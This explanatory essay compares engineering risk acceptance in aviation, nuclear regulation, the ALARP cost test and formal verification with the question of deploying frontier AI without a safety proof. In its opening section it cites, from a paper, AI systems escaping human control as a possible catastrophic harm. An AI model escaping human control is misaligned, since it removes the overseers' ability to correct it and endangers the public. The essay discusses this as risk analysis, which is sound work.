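# Acceptable risk without proof: what engineering safety standards imply for AI

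## Risk, proof and the three positions

Regulators license aircraft and nuclear reactors knowing that both carry some risk of killing people. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight of them were fatal, about one for every 4.8 million flights, and 394 people on board died. The toll varies from year to year (72 deaths in 2023, 244 in 2024) and has averaged about 208 over the past decade.

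The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear reactors, to ensure "adequate protection" of the public. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that adequate protection almost certainly will not mean zero risk. The judges quoted the Supreme Court's comparison with driving a car, which few people would call unsafe even though it carries some risk of an accident.

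Nobody has proved mathematically that an airliner or a reactor is safe. Regulators ask for assurance instead, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence in a system's safety. They set a limit on the remaining risk, look for evidence that the design stays within it, and in many industries weigh further protection against its cost.

People disagree about whether society can accept artificial intelligence on similar terms. They disagree mostly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) include among its possible harms cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help for terrorists who want biological weapons, and systems that escape human control. They also point out that a company that releases such a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has quantified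 that risk.

### The vocabulary of risk

Most of the terms come from *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC wrote for the committees that draft technical standards. Guide 51 predates today's AI models, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as its main reference on safety.

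A hazard is a potential source of harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and how likely people are to be able to avoid the harm. A tank of chlorine is the same hazard wherever it sits, but the risk is much larger beside a school than in a desert. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have taken protective measures. Some risk always remains because, according to ISO/IEC, every product includes hazards.

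ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", where tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context based on the current values of society. A machine can therefore stop being safe without changing. If a cheap improvement becomes available, or the public becomes less willing to accept a certain kind of accident, the tolerable level may drop below the machine's risk. ISO/IEC accordingly call for the level to be reviewed when technology or knowledge makes improvements economically feasible. They also discourage using "safe" as an adjective, because buyers take it to mean that there is no risk, and they prefer the name "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

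ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but British regulators distinguish them slightly. They call a risk tolerable when they permit it only on condition that its owner keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. "Acceptable risk" is more general and means a level of residual risk that a regulator or a society permits for a stated activity.

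### A proof about two valves

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by machine, that a model of a system satisfies a written specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do.

A chemical plant feeds two liquids into a vessel, one through valve A and the other through valve B. The liquids react violently, so the valves must never be open at the same time. An operator has a button for each valve. Ten times a second, a controller reads the buttons and its own last commands, then commands each valve to be open or shut. Of the four possible combinations, the specification is that the controller never commands both valves to be open.

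An engineer might begin with the same rule for both valves: open a valve if its button is pressed and the other valve is not already open. This rule fails when both valves are shut and the operator presses both buttons at once, because each check passes and both valves open. A tester who presses one button and then the other will not find the fault. To repair it, the engineer gives A priority. The rule for A stays the same, but B now opens only if A's button is also up.

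With three permitted states and four combinations of buttons there are twelve cases to check. Each cell gives the controller's next command.

| Command now | No button | Button A | Button B | Both buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shut | Both shut | A open | B open | A open |
| A open | Both shut | A open | Both shut | A open |
| B open | Both shut | Both shut | B open | Both shut |

The state "both open" appears nowhere in the table. The controller starts with both valves shut, and every step from a permitted state leads to another permitted state, so by induction it never reaches that state, however long it runs. The same result follows more directly from the fact that the controller opens A only when A's button is down and B only when A's button is up, since the button can't be down and up at once.

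A tester could check all twelve cases for a controller this small. This becomes impossible as controllers grow, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, and 300 bits give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. When proof tools can handle larger controllers, they reason from the rules, as the short argument does, instead of checking each state.

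The proof covers only the controller's commands. If grit jams valve A open, the controller still commands A to shut, records it as shut, and opens B when the operator asks. The liquids then mix, even though every line of the proof remains true.

The model of the plant may also be wrong. The proof assumes that a valve is shut as soon as the controller commands it to close. The table includes a pause with both valves shut whenever the operator switches from one to the other, but the pause may last only a tenth of a second. If the real valve takes two seconds to close, B begins to open before A has closed.

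Then there is the specification itself, which forbids two valves from being open together when the actual danger is two liquids meeting. If A half fills the vessel and shuts, and B opens afterwards onto what A left behind, the controller has obeyed its specification to the letter and the vessel may still burst. (A controller that never opened either valve would satisfy the specification as well, and would be useless.)

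An engineer can fix each of these faults by adding a position sensor and the closing time to the model, rewriting the specification to require an empty vessel, and redoing the proof. The new proof covers more than the old one, but it also depends on new assumptions, including that the sensor is accurate.

ISO/IEC would instead have her consider, in order of priority, inherently safe design, guards and protective devices, and information for users. Here the best measure might be a single three-way valve that physically cannot connect both feeds at once. A sensor that blocks B until A has closed would come second, and a warning notice on the control panel would come last. ISO/IEC rank the measures this way because those built into a design tend to keep working, whereas even good protective devices can fail or be bypassed, and people do not always follow instructions. The three-way valve would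 do nothing about the liquid already in the vessel, so the specification would still need correcting.

### Correct, low-risk and justified

People who call a system safe may mean that it has been proved correct, that its estimated risk is low, or that its benefits and the cost of further protection justify whatever risk it carries. These are separate claims, and the valve example can illustrate the differences.

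Suppose valve A fails to shut once in 10,000 closings, and the plant runs 1,000 batches a year. In each batch, A shuts and then B opens. The expected number of accidents is 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years, so the plant is dangerous even though the proof is still valid.

If the sensor is added and misses a jammed valve once in 100 times, the expected number of accidents falls to 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. Unlike a claim about the controller's logic, this estimate depends on how accurately the failure rates describe the real world. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the failures are independent, but the grit that jams the valve might foul the sensor too. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives a target for catastrophic failures on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.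 The FAA generally regards a calculation alone as insufficient evidence of meeting that target, because the analysis is itself uncertain.

An estimate of one accident in a thousand years isn't enough to decide whether a plant's risk is acceptable. A second, independent sensor might reduce the risk to one accident in 100,000 years. If the sensor costs a few hundred pounds, the owner has no good excuse for leaving it out. If it costs ten million and nobody ever goes near the vessel, the owner could reasonably refuse. The decision depends on what the plant produces, who could be hurt and what else the money could do.

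Any of the three claims can hold without the others. An airliner's risk is low although nobody has proved the aircraft correct. An operation that kills one patient in twenty is not low-risk, but it may be justified for a patient who would otherwise die.

US nuclear law, as the D.C. Circuit read it in 1987, draws the line between low risk and justified risk unusually sharply. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires, and must impose it on every plant, without regard to cost. Only when it considers protection beyond that level may it weigh costs against benefits. The court struck down an NRC rule on safety upgrades to existing plants because the rule let costs influence where the level of adequate protection lay. It relied in part on a 1973 licensing decision, *Maine Yankee*, which put the principle in one line: a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". (One of the three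 judges agreed that costs may count beyond the adequate level, but declined to join what he called the court's extended dictum on adequate protection itself.)

ISO/IEC, by contrast, include cost among the factors that may determine tolerable risk, so cost is part of their definition of "safe". Under the court's reading, a plant that falls short of adequate protection must make the improvement however expensive it is, whereas under the ISO/IEC definition the expense can be part of the reason for calling the plant safe as it stands.

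For AI, the stricter separation seems better. Koessler and colleagues take a similar approach, counting only harm as risk and considering benefits when someone has to choose how much risk to accept. They also judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were still highly unreliable. When estimates are that weak and the hoped-for benefits are large, people can easily accept a strong case for the benefits in place of the missing evidence about risk.

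### Three positions on frontier AI

Developers can justify the risk of frontier AI without proof by meeting the standards that regulators already apply to aircraft and reactors. These require developers to state a limit on residual risk, show evidence that the system stays within it, and add further protection until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the gain. Formal verification is then one kind of evidence among several, useful where available but not required for approval.

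The opposing view is that nobody should deploy an AI system capable of catastrophic harm until a machine-checkable proof shows that it meets a safety specification. A research programme called guaranteed safe AI aims to make such proofs possible.

A third view is that frontier AI does not yet meet either standard, because developers can neither prove that it is safe nor offer the reliable risk estimates and agreed limits that other dangerous industries use. People who hold this view oppose deployment until developers meet at least one of the standards, but they need not decide which is right in the long run.

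Much of the disagreement is about evidence. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, which provides a lot of data on how often aircraft crash. It is far from clear that testing and experience can show a failure to be extremely rare when it has never happened and the system changes every few months. There are also doubts about proof. Even a system with two valves and two buttons leaves a lot of room for error in its specification, so it is uncertain whether anyone can write an adequate one for a model that converses, writes software and acts on the internet, or whether the cost of proving it would be bearable. Driverless cars complicate both issues, because their software learns from data much as frontier models do, and regulators have allowed them on public roads without a proof. People disagree about how far that precedent extends.

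The positions also differ on who sets the limit. In aviation, the regulator decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen, as Ziosi and colleagues note, whereas frontier developers mostly apply their own thresholds. These are usually capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards, and companies apply them differently. Better evidence would not settle whether a catastrophe on the largest scale, one that nobody could compensate for or learn from afterwards, can have an acceptable probability.

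## The case for accepting risk without proof: the cost test

Nobody can reduce the risk of a useful machine to zero. An engineer can always add another sensor or test for another year, but each addition usually removes less risk than the one before, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Even with a proof that the controller meets its specification, the owner of the two-valve plant would still have to decide how much to spend on reducing the remaining risk, because the vessel could burst while the controller worked exactly as specified.

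Money spent on reducing one danger also can't be spent on reducing others. If an owner pays £20 million for a measure that will prevent one death on average, and road barriers would prevent a death for £2 million, the same money could have saved ten people. This argument is weaker if nobody would have spent the savings on barriers. The economist John Fingleton (2025) gives an example from nature protection in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the British prime minister. The builders of HS2, a high-speed railway, spent £100 million on a tunnel to shield about 300 rare bats. A £180,000 grant covered a charity's horseshoe bat programmes across the whole country, and a single site in Devon had over 1,100 bats. Fingleton estimates that the grant was at least 1,000 times as cost-effective per bat, even if the railway would have killed all 300.

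Refusing a technology can also cause harm. One of the reactors at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in Somerset, should produce about 12 terawatt hours of electricity a year. Fingleton calculates that using this electricity instead of gas power could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. Burning gas also damages people's health. An official who blocks a reactor over a tiny radiation risk leaves those harms in place, although nobody is likely to blame the official for them. Blocking an AI system could also leave harms in place if the system would do a dangerous job better than the people who do it now.

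On this view, a formal proof is a safety measure like a sensor or a three-way valve, and an owner should buy it when it removes enough risk for its price. But the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who save the money. To address this, British regulators set upper limits on individual risk that apply however large the benefits are. Below those limits, British law requires owners to spend more on safety than they would have to if costs and benefits were weighed equally.

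### From a colliery roadway to three regions

The test goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued. The Coal Board had a defence if it could show that preventing the collapse was not reasonably practicable. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. He may leave out the precaution only if he shows that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board lost because it had not shown this.

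Asquith's test is weighted towards safety. A measure that costs twice what the reduction in risk is worth fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but under *Edwards* the owner may still have to pay for it.

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 required employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is the legal basis of ALARP, but it gave no figures. In 1987 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power stations is tolerable. HSE produced a framework with three regions of risk the following year and extended it to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), or R2P2.

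| Region | One person's risk of death per year | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Keep the risk ALARP, although regulators will not usually press for more |

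The upper limits are not demanding. If 1,000 workers at a site each faced the maximum risk, about one would die each year. The limit for the public is ten times stricter because the owner imposes the risk on them for the wider benefit of society. Regulators set these limits as policy, but the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable is law and applies in all three regions. The limits also cover only the risk to each individual, so accidents that kill many people at once need separate limits.

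Most owners never calculate whether a safety measure's cost is justified by the risk it would remove. HSE expects them to start from relevant good practice, the established standards and methods that control a risk effectively and proportionately. A business with ordinary hazards can usually satisfy the law by adopting it. In more dangerous industries, regulators sometimes also expect owners to do the calculation for further measures. Frontier AI developers have had little time to establish good practice, so they would have to rely more on the calculation to pass the test.

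### How much an owner must spend

Suppose a plant exposes 200 people to a yearly risk of death of 5 in 100,000 each. A new measure would cut this to 1 in 100,000 and would last for 30 years. The number of deaths it would prevent, on average, is

200 people × 30 years × 4/100,000 = 0.24.

To compare this with a cost, the owner needs the value of preventing a fatality. This is the sum a government uses to price a reduction in risk that would save one life on average, not the worth of any particular person. Governments use the kind of figure found by adding up what people would pay to reduce their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one death among them. The bat tunnel gives a rough idea of the current British value. It cost about £333,000 per bat, which Fingleton puts at one sixth of the Treasury's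 value for a human life, implying a Treasury figure of about £2 million.

The measure is therefore worth 0.24 × £2 million = £480,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, the owner must buy it at any price up to £1.44 million, and may refuse at £1.5 million. (This leaves out injuries and property damage, which would raise the figure, and any discounting of later years, which would lower it.)

No statute fixes the factor. According to Fingleton, the nuclear industry has in practice used 10 for an installation at the top of the tolerable region and 1 where the risk becomes broadly acceptable. The same measure could be compulsory up to £4.8 million at a factor of 10 but only up to £480,000 at a factor of 1, so an owner who disputes the cost would do better to contest the factor than the value placed on a life.

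### When a proof becomes compulsory

The same calculation can be applied to a proof. A sensor makes the plant safer whenever a valve jams, but a proof reduces risk only if attempting it exposes a fault in the controller that testing missed and the engineer then repairs it. Suppose engineers think there is a one-in-ten chance that such a fault remains, and that it would add 1 in 10,000 to each person's yearly risk. The proof would then reduce each person's yearly risk by 1 in 100,000 on average.

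The owner must buy the proof if its price is no more than

disproportion factor × value of preventing a fatality × people × years × yearly risk removed.

With a factor of 3, £2 million a life and 30 years of use, the highest compulsory prices are as follows.

| People at risk | Proof removes 1 in 100,000 a year | Proof removes 1 in 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | £360,000 | £3,600 |
| 20,000 | £36 million | £360,000 |
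| 1 million | £1.8 billion | £18 million |

A proof costing £3 million would be optional for the plant with 200 people, but compulsory once exposure reached 50,000 person-years, or about 1,700 people over 30 years. Because software can run in many places, nine identical plants using the same controller would also justify the proof, although their owners might have to share the cost.

The cost test can therefore favour requiring proof. If a system put 60 million people at risk and a proof removed only 1 in 10 million from each person's yearly risk, the proof would prevent six deaths a year. With the factor of 3, it would be compulsory at a cost of up to £36 million for every year of use. Someone who wants proofs for powerful AI could accept the whole ALARP framework and argue from the number of people exposed.

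However, several things reduce how much the test can require a developer or operator to spend on a proof. A proof covers one version of a system, so if the developer replaces that version after six months, the 30 years in the calculation become half a year and the £1.8 billion in the table falls to £30 million. Cheaper measures also come first. If an inexpensive sensor already prevents nine in ten of the accidents that the fault would cause, the proof for the small plant is worth £36,000 instead of £360,000. Nobody has to do what is physically impossible under *Edwards*, so if no one can produce a useful proof for a frontier model, the test can't require one.

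That last point helps developers less than it seems to. The cost test is for deciding what to do about a risk inside the tolerable region, and a developer must first show that the risk is there. If the risk is above the upper limit, the developer can't justify carrying on by saying that proof is impossible. The calculation also needs a figure for the risk that each measure removes. The one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault was a guess, and if engineers had guessed one in a thousand, the maximum price at which the measure was compulsory would have fallen a hundredfold. Koessler and colleagues judged in 2024 that estimates of AI risk were unreliable, so a developer could reach almost any answer by choosing suitable inputs.

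For narrower systems, the numbers can be good enough to apply the test. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), from institutions including HSE and the Alan Turing Institute, applied a version of it to a neural network used to find defects in X-ray images of welds. Their paper, *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, compares three options: an inspector at £350 an image, the network alone, and a hybrid in which an inspector rechecks an image whenever the network reports one of the two more serious defects. It assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake, which is unrealistic but makes the comparison as hard as possible for the network.

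The network classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. It passed 2 of 64 cracked welds as sound, and it correctly identified all 60 welds with lack of penetration, a defect in which the weld doesn't reach all the way through the joint. Di Francesco and colleagues used a statistical method that starts by treating the network's four possible answers as equally likely, then updates on the test results. After 60 successes, the method still gives a 1-in-64 chance that the network will pass the next weld with this defect as sound. Under their assumptions, a failure costs a little under £100,000 on average, so the chance of a miss adds an expected cost of about £1,500 for every weld with this defect, more than four times the inspector's fee. Further successful tests would reduce that expected cost.

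The hybrid could be worth using on one construction project and not on another, even if the network's error rate was the same on both. If all the defects were cracks, the hybrid was the best choice only where more than 87.2% of the welds were sound. If they were all porosity, a less serious defect, the threshold was 82.4%. These results required no proof, but the task had four possible outputs, a human alternative with a known price, and failures whose cost an engineer could estimate. A general-purpose model's possible outputs and failures can't be reduced to a short list.

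Di Francesco and colleagues' definition of risk is also a problem. It counts good outcomes as negative risk, so a large enough benefit can cancel a serious harm. This is tolerable for welds, where harms and benefits are both measured in things like repair bills. For frontier AI, it would erase the distinction between low risk and justified risk that Koessler and colleagues tried to preserve.

### The British dispute over the ratchet

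Fingleton argues that in the nuclear industry ALARP sometimes forces risk ever lower, even when the benefit is negligible or the cost disproportionate. His best evidence concerns radiation doses. Regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), which assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold. Under this model, each millisievert (mSv), a unit of dose, adds about 0.005% to a person's chance of dying of cancer. The legal limit for workers, 20 mSv a year, therefore corresponds to a risk of 1 in 1,000, the top of R2P2's tolerable region.

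The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear safety in Britain, applied the same model to very low doses. A risk of 1 in a million a year corresponds to 0.02 mSv, which ONR adopted as its annual objective for people living near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from nature and medicine, and people in Cornwall receive 8.3 mSv because of radon gas. One transatlantic flight gives a passenger about four times the annual objective. The dose objectives also seem to have worked as a ratchet. Regulators lowered them in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, though ONR acknowledges that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

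Defenders of the objectives reply that inspectors use them only to decide when to stop asking for more. Fingleton answers that companies treat them as targets anyway, partly because ONR describes them as reflecting modern standards and expectations.

Good practice can rise in a similar way when inspectors expect the next plant to have the latest plant's features. Hitachi-GE submitted its Advanced Boiling Water Reactor for British approval with the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, as is usual for the type. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing a 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B, which has a fundamentally different design. They proposed alternatives including ramps, and one version needed a 230-metre structure that would have meant redesigning the site. Fingleton reports that some of the alternatives would have increased risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the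 argument had taken a lot of time and money.

The same reactor's designers added expensive air filters that reduced the dose from emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If Fingleton means the public limit of 1 mSv a year, the filters removed a risk of about 1 in 200 million a year. Among 10,000 neighbours over 60 years, that would prevent 0.003 deaths, a benefit worth £6,000, or £60,000 with a disproportion factor of 10. The filters would almost certainly have failed the cost test.

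This suggests that the main fault lies in how people use ALARP. Fingleton found that a large majority of nuclear ALARP assessments rest on qualitative arguments, with little cost-benefit analysis. Companies rarely challenge inspectors because they fear delay, and many are near-monopolies with little financial reason to save money. When the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, did argue for more proportionate earthquake protection in a new building, it saved about £94 million and nine months under the existing law. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* suggests that people also push ALARP to its limit because they regard the consequences of a nuclear failure as so severe.

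Some of the most striking costs in the review were not caused by ALARP. Hinkley Point C has spent £700 million on protecting fish because of habitats law, including on measures that would save 0.083 salmon a year, according to the developer's modelling. At Winfrith, a reactor site being dismantled in Dorset, a change of regulator during asbestos removal caused a year's delay and cost about £8.5 million, mainly because the new regulator wanted a second licence. Fingleton also leaves out references to the evidence behind his case studies, so that contributors could speak openly. The Construction Index's *Nuclear taskforce calls for regulatory reform* reports his estimate that the reforms could save tens of billions of pounds in decommissioning alone, but that figure covers the whole package. His cases make it plausible that ALARP has raised costs, but they don't show by how much.

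Fingleton recommended that the government define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector and direct regulators to treat broadly acceptable risks as ALARP unless there are strong and compelling reasons not to. He also wanted to replace gross disproportion with ordinary proportionality. He points out that courts in older cases considered only whether a precaution was disproportionate, and that other countries don't use the stricter test. In 2011 Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark is binding, and the law firm Burges Salmon reads the recommendation as an attempt to give effect to it.

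In the worked example, ordinary proportionality (a factor of 1) would reduce the most an owner must spend from £1.44 million to £480,000, so the owner could refuse a £1 million measure that is compulsory at a factor of 3. There is good reason to keep some margin, because the owner usually does the calculation, pays for the measure, and benefits from a low estimate of the risk. A disproportion factor protects other people against errors in the owner's favour. This argument is stronger for AI, where developers make their own estimates from much poorer data. It would support a high factor for AI even if Britain dropped the factor for reactors.

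Another part of Fingleton's proposed test would be riskier to copy. He would have decision-makers consider whether a safety measure might prevent a desirable activity. Almost any AI developer could claim this about a strict safety requirement, and the more valuable its product promised to be, the less safety it might have to provide.

### After the review

According to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), the government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in March 2026. In the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), however, ministers promised to define "gross disproportion" in legislation instead of replacing it, and to maintain the present level of protection for workers and the public. They planned to consult by the summer and finish by the end of the year. A definition could preserve a large margin or reduce it almost to nothing, so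 owners can't tell from the promise alone how much they will have to spend.

Ministers kept the LNT model, the legal dose limits and the three-region framework, but promised an expert panel to clarify how the nuclear sector should apply the three regions, with a report due by June 2026. According to a UK Parliament transcript, the Chancellor also wrote to the industry to ask how organisations intended to increase their appetite for risk within the law.

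The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published draft changes to its Safety Assessment Principles, the guidance its inspectors use, before it had the panel's findings. The *ONR Consultation Document* (2026), dated 27 July, proposed renaming its objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels" and raising the dose figures from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year for people off site, and from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv for workers on site who don't handle radiation. Once a plant meets a level, inspectors should not seek further improvements.

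On the LNT model, 0.1 mSv corresponds to a risk of 5 in a million a year, five times R2P2's threshold for a broadly acceptable risk. That is still a small risk, and the dose is a tenth of the legal limit. The Office for Nuclear Regulation justified its proposal to relax the figures by pointing to doses around existing sites, modern designs and how accurately people can measure doses. It cited no new estimate of harm. Regulators had also tightened the figures in 2006 without evidence that radiation was more dangerous.

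The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR intends to publish the final principles by the end of 2026 and changes to the risk framework once it has the panel's findings. The rest of the programme is running late. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days overdue. The same day, ONR announced a policy explaining that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept, not a legal requirement. In November, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reported that the government still planned to complete the overhaul by the end of 2027.

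Public trust may be the reform's weak point. SEC Newgate, a communications consultancy, welcomed the review in *Nuclear options* but warned that some of its recommendations would need careful explanation. Fingleton insists that he does not intend to weaken safety, and most of the organisations he consulted stressed how much people trust British regulators. But a company may struggle to explain to its neighbours why the regulator has raised a dose level fivefold, even when the risk is tiny.

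### Radiation rules in the United States

The American counterpart of ALARP in radiation protection is ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". The NRC's rules define it as making every reasonable effort to keep doses as far below the legal limits as is practical, taking into account technology, economics and the benefits of nuclear energy. The definition therefore includes cost, but Epstein, an advocate of nuclear power, complains in *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA* that in practice ALARA has come to mean any technically feasible reduction, with little regard for cost.

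President Trump ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reconsider both ALARA and the LNT model. The NRC proposed new rules on 1 July 2026. As Epstein describes them, the rules would let operators weigh reductions below the dose limit against their cost, which is close to ordinary proportionality. But the NRC kept the LNT model. Devanney's *Reconsidering LNT* quotes its conclusion that there is "insufficient evidence to refute" the model.

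Both writers think the NRC has conceded too little. Devanney argues that the model ignores the body's ability to repair DNA, and objects that the NRC offered no data to support the model. The NRC answers that repair can reduce the harm without eliminating it, so repair doesn't show that there is a threshold. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, also still supports the model, while acknowledging that the effects of low doses are uncertain.

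Epstein would raise the dose limit by up to 50 times and require no reductions below it. He claims that ALARA adds tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to the cost of a single plant, but he also reports the NRC's estimate that replacing it would save the whole industry only about $9.5 million a year. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless either the savings come mostly from plants not yet built or the new rule would change little in practice. Epstein says the real cost comes from the LNT model, and he cites a Breakthrough Institute estimate that abandoning it would save tens of billions of dollars by 2050.

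Other critics oppose loosening the rules at all. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear advertised a June event whose speakers included a former NRC commissioner and a physicist from the Union of Concerned Scientists (*Watch the Hill Briefing on nuclear power risks*, 2026). The organisers warned that scrapping safety regulations to power AI would bring high costs and serious safety, climate and security risks. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) is more moderate. It supports the wider overhaul's aim of making NRC licensing faster and more consistent, but warned Congress and the administration not to damage public confidence in the NRC's independence and expertise.

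## Numerical failure targets in aviation, nuclear power and industrial control

Regulators can measure the radiation dose that a nuclear plant's neighbours receive in an ordinary year, but not the chance of an accident that has never happened there. Engineers calculate that chance from the failures that might lead to the accident. Aviation, nuclear power and industrial control all have numerical targets for such calculations. The targets apply mostly to hardware, and regulators control software mainly through how developers write and test it.

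### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British aviation authorities in the 1960s estimated the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and, as a rough estimate, attributed a tenth of them to faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems together should cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

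It was impractical to analyse every hazard and check that the probabilities added up to less than that. The authorities therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning different system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the total:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the Concorde values since. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. Air taxis have no accident record from which to derive such a limit.

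The FAA calls a failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to happen in the entire working life of all aircraft of one type. Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of a type for 3,000 hours a year over 30 years, or 90 million hours. A failure at the limit of one per billion flight hours would happen 0.09 times on average. But if the aircraft had 100 such failure conditions, all at the limit, they would cause nine accidents on average. The FAA stresses that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

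The fatal accident rate is now much lower than in the 1960s. In 2025 there was one fatal accident per 4.8 million flights. If the average flight lasted two hours, that is about one per 10 million hours from all causes, including weather and pilot error. The British authorities had allowed that rate for system failures alone.

The limits are looser for less serious failures. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule behind the current guidance, added the "hazardous" class, and the American terms now match EASA's.

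| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths or serious injuries outside the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
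| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Manufacturers don't have to calculate anything for minor failures. For hazardous and catastrophic ones, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the figure in the table, because data on how often components fail are imprecise.

### Failures that a low probability cannot excuse

The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. If one broken bolt in a control system would bring down the aircraft, the manufacturer can't justify the design by showing that the bolt breaks once in a trillion hours. The designer must assume that the bolt will break and show that the aircraft survives. European rules contain the same assumption, according to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm. The FAA makes an exception where any experienced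 person would conclude that the failure would not happen, but it doesn't let anyone use probabilities to reach that conclusion.

Catastrophic failures that meet the rule therefore usually require at least two things to go wrong. Suppose an alarm can break unnoticed and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of already being broken when the crew needs it. The fault it should detect must then occur no more than about once in a million hours, since 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 is one in a billion.

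As with the valve and its sensor, that multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Two flight computers may have separate power supplies but run the same program, so one programming error could disable both at once. An AI developer who used two copies of a model to check each other's work would have the same problem. The copies share whatever mistakes they learned in training, so multiplying their error rates would make the pair look far more reliable than it is.

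The FAA doesn't put a number on every risk. It exempts evacuation slides and emergency lighting from the probability limits because it can't work out how likely the many kinds of evacuation are, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It also considers it infeasible to calculate how often pilots will make mistakes. If the crew can recognise a warning and the response won't overload them, the analysis may assume that they respond correctly. In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them.

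The FAA's analysis of outside events also excludes sabotage and other deliberate acts, so an airliner's failure rate does not include hijackings, which governments try to prevent in other ways. A frontier AI analysis with the same exclusion would miss much of the risk, since several of the worst harms people fear involve someone misusing a model that works as its developer intended.

### American nuclear safety goals

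The safety goals the NRC adopted in 1986 start from the risk to people living near a reactor. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death that an average person nearby faces from all other accidents. Running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives the usual numerical versions of the safety goals for nuclear plants. The yearly risk of prompt death should not exceed 5 in 10 million for someone within a mile of the plant's boundary, and the yearly risk of fatal cancer should not exceed 2 in a million for someone within ten miles. These figures imply that an American's yearly risk is about 1 in 2,000 for fatal accidents and 1 in 500 for fatal cancer.

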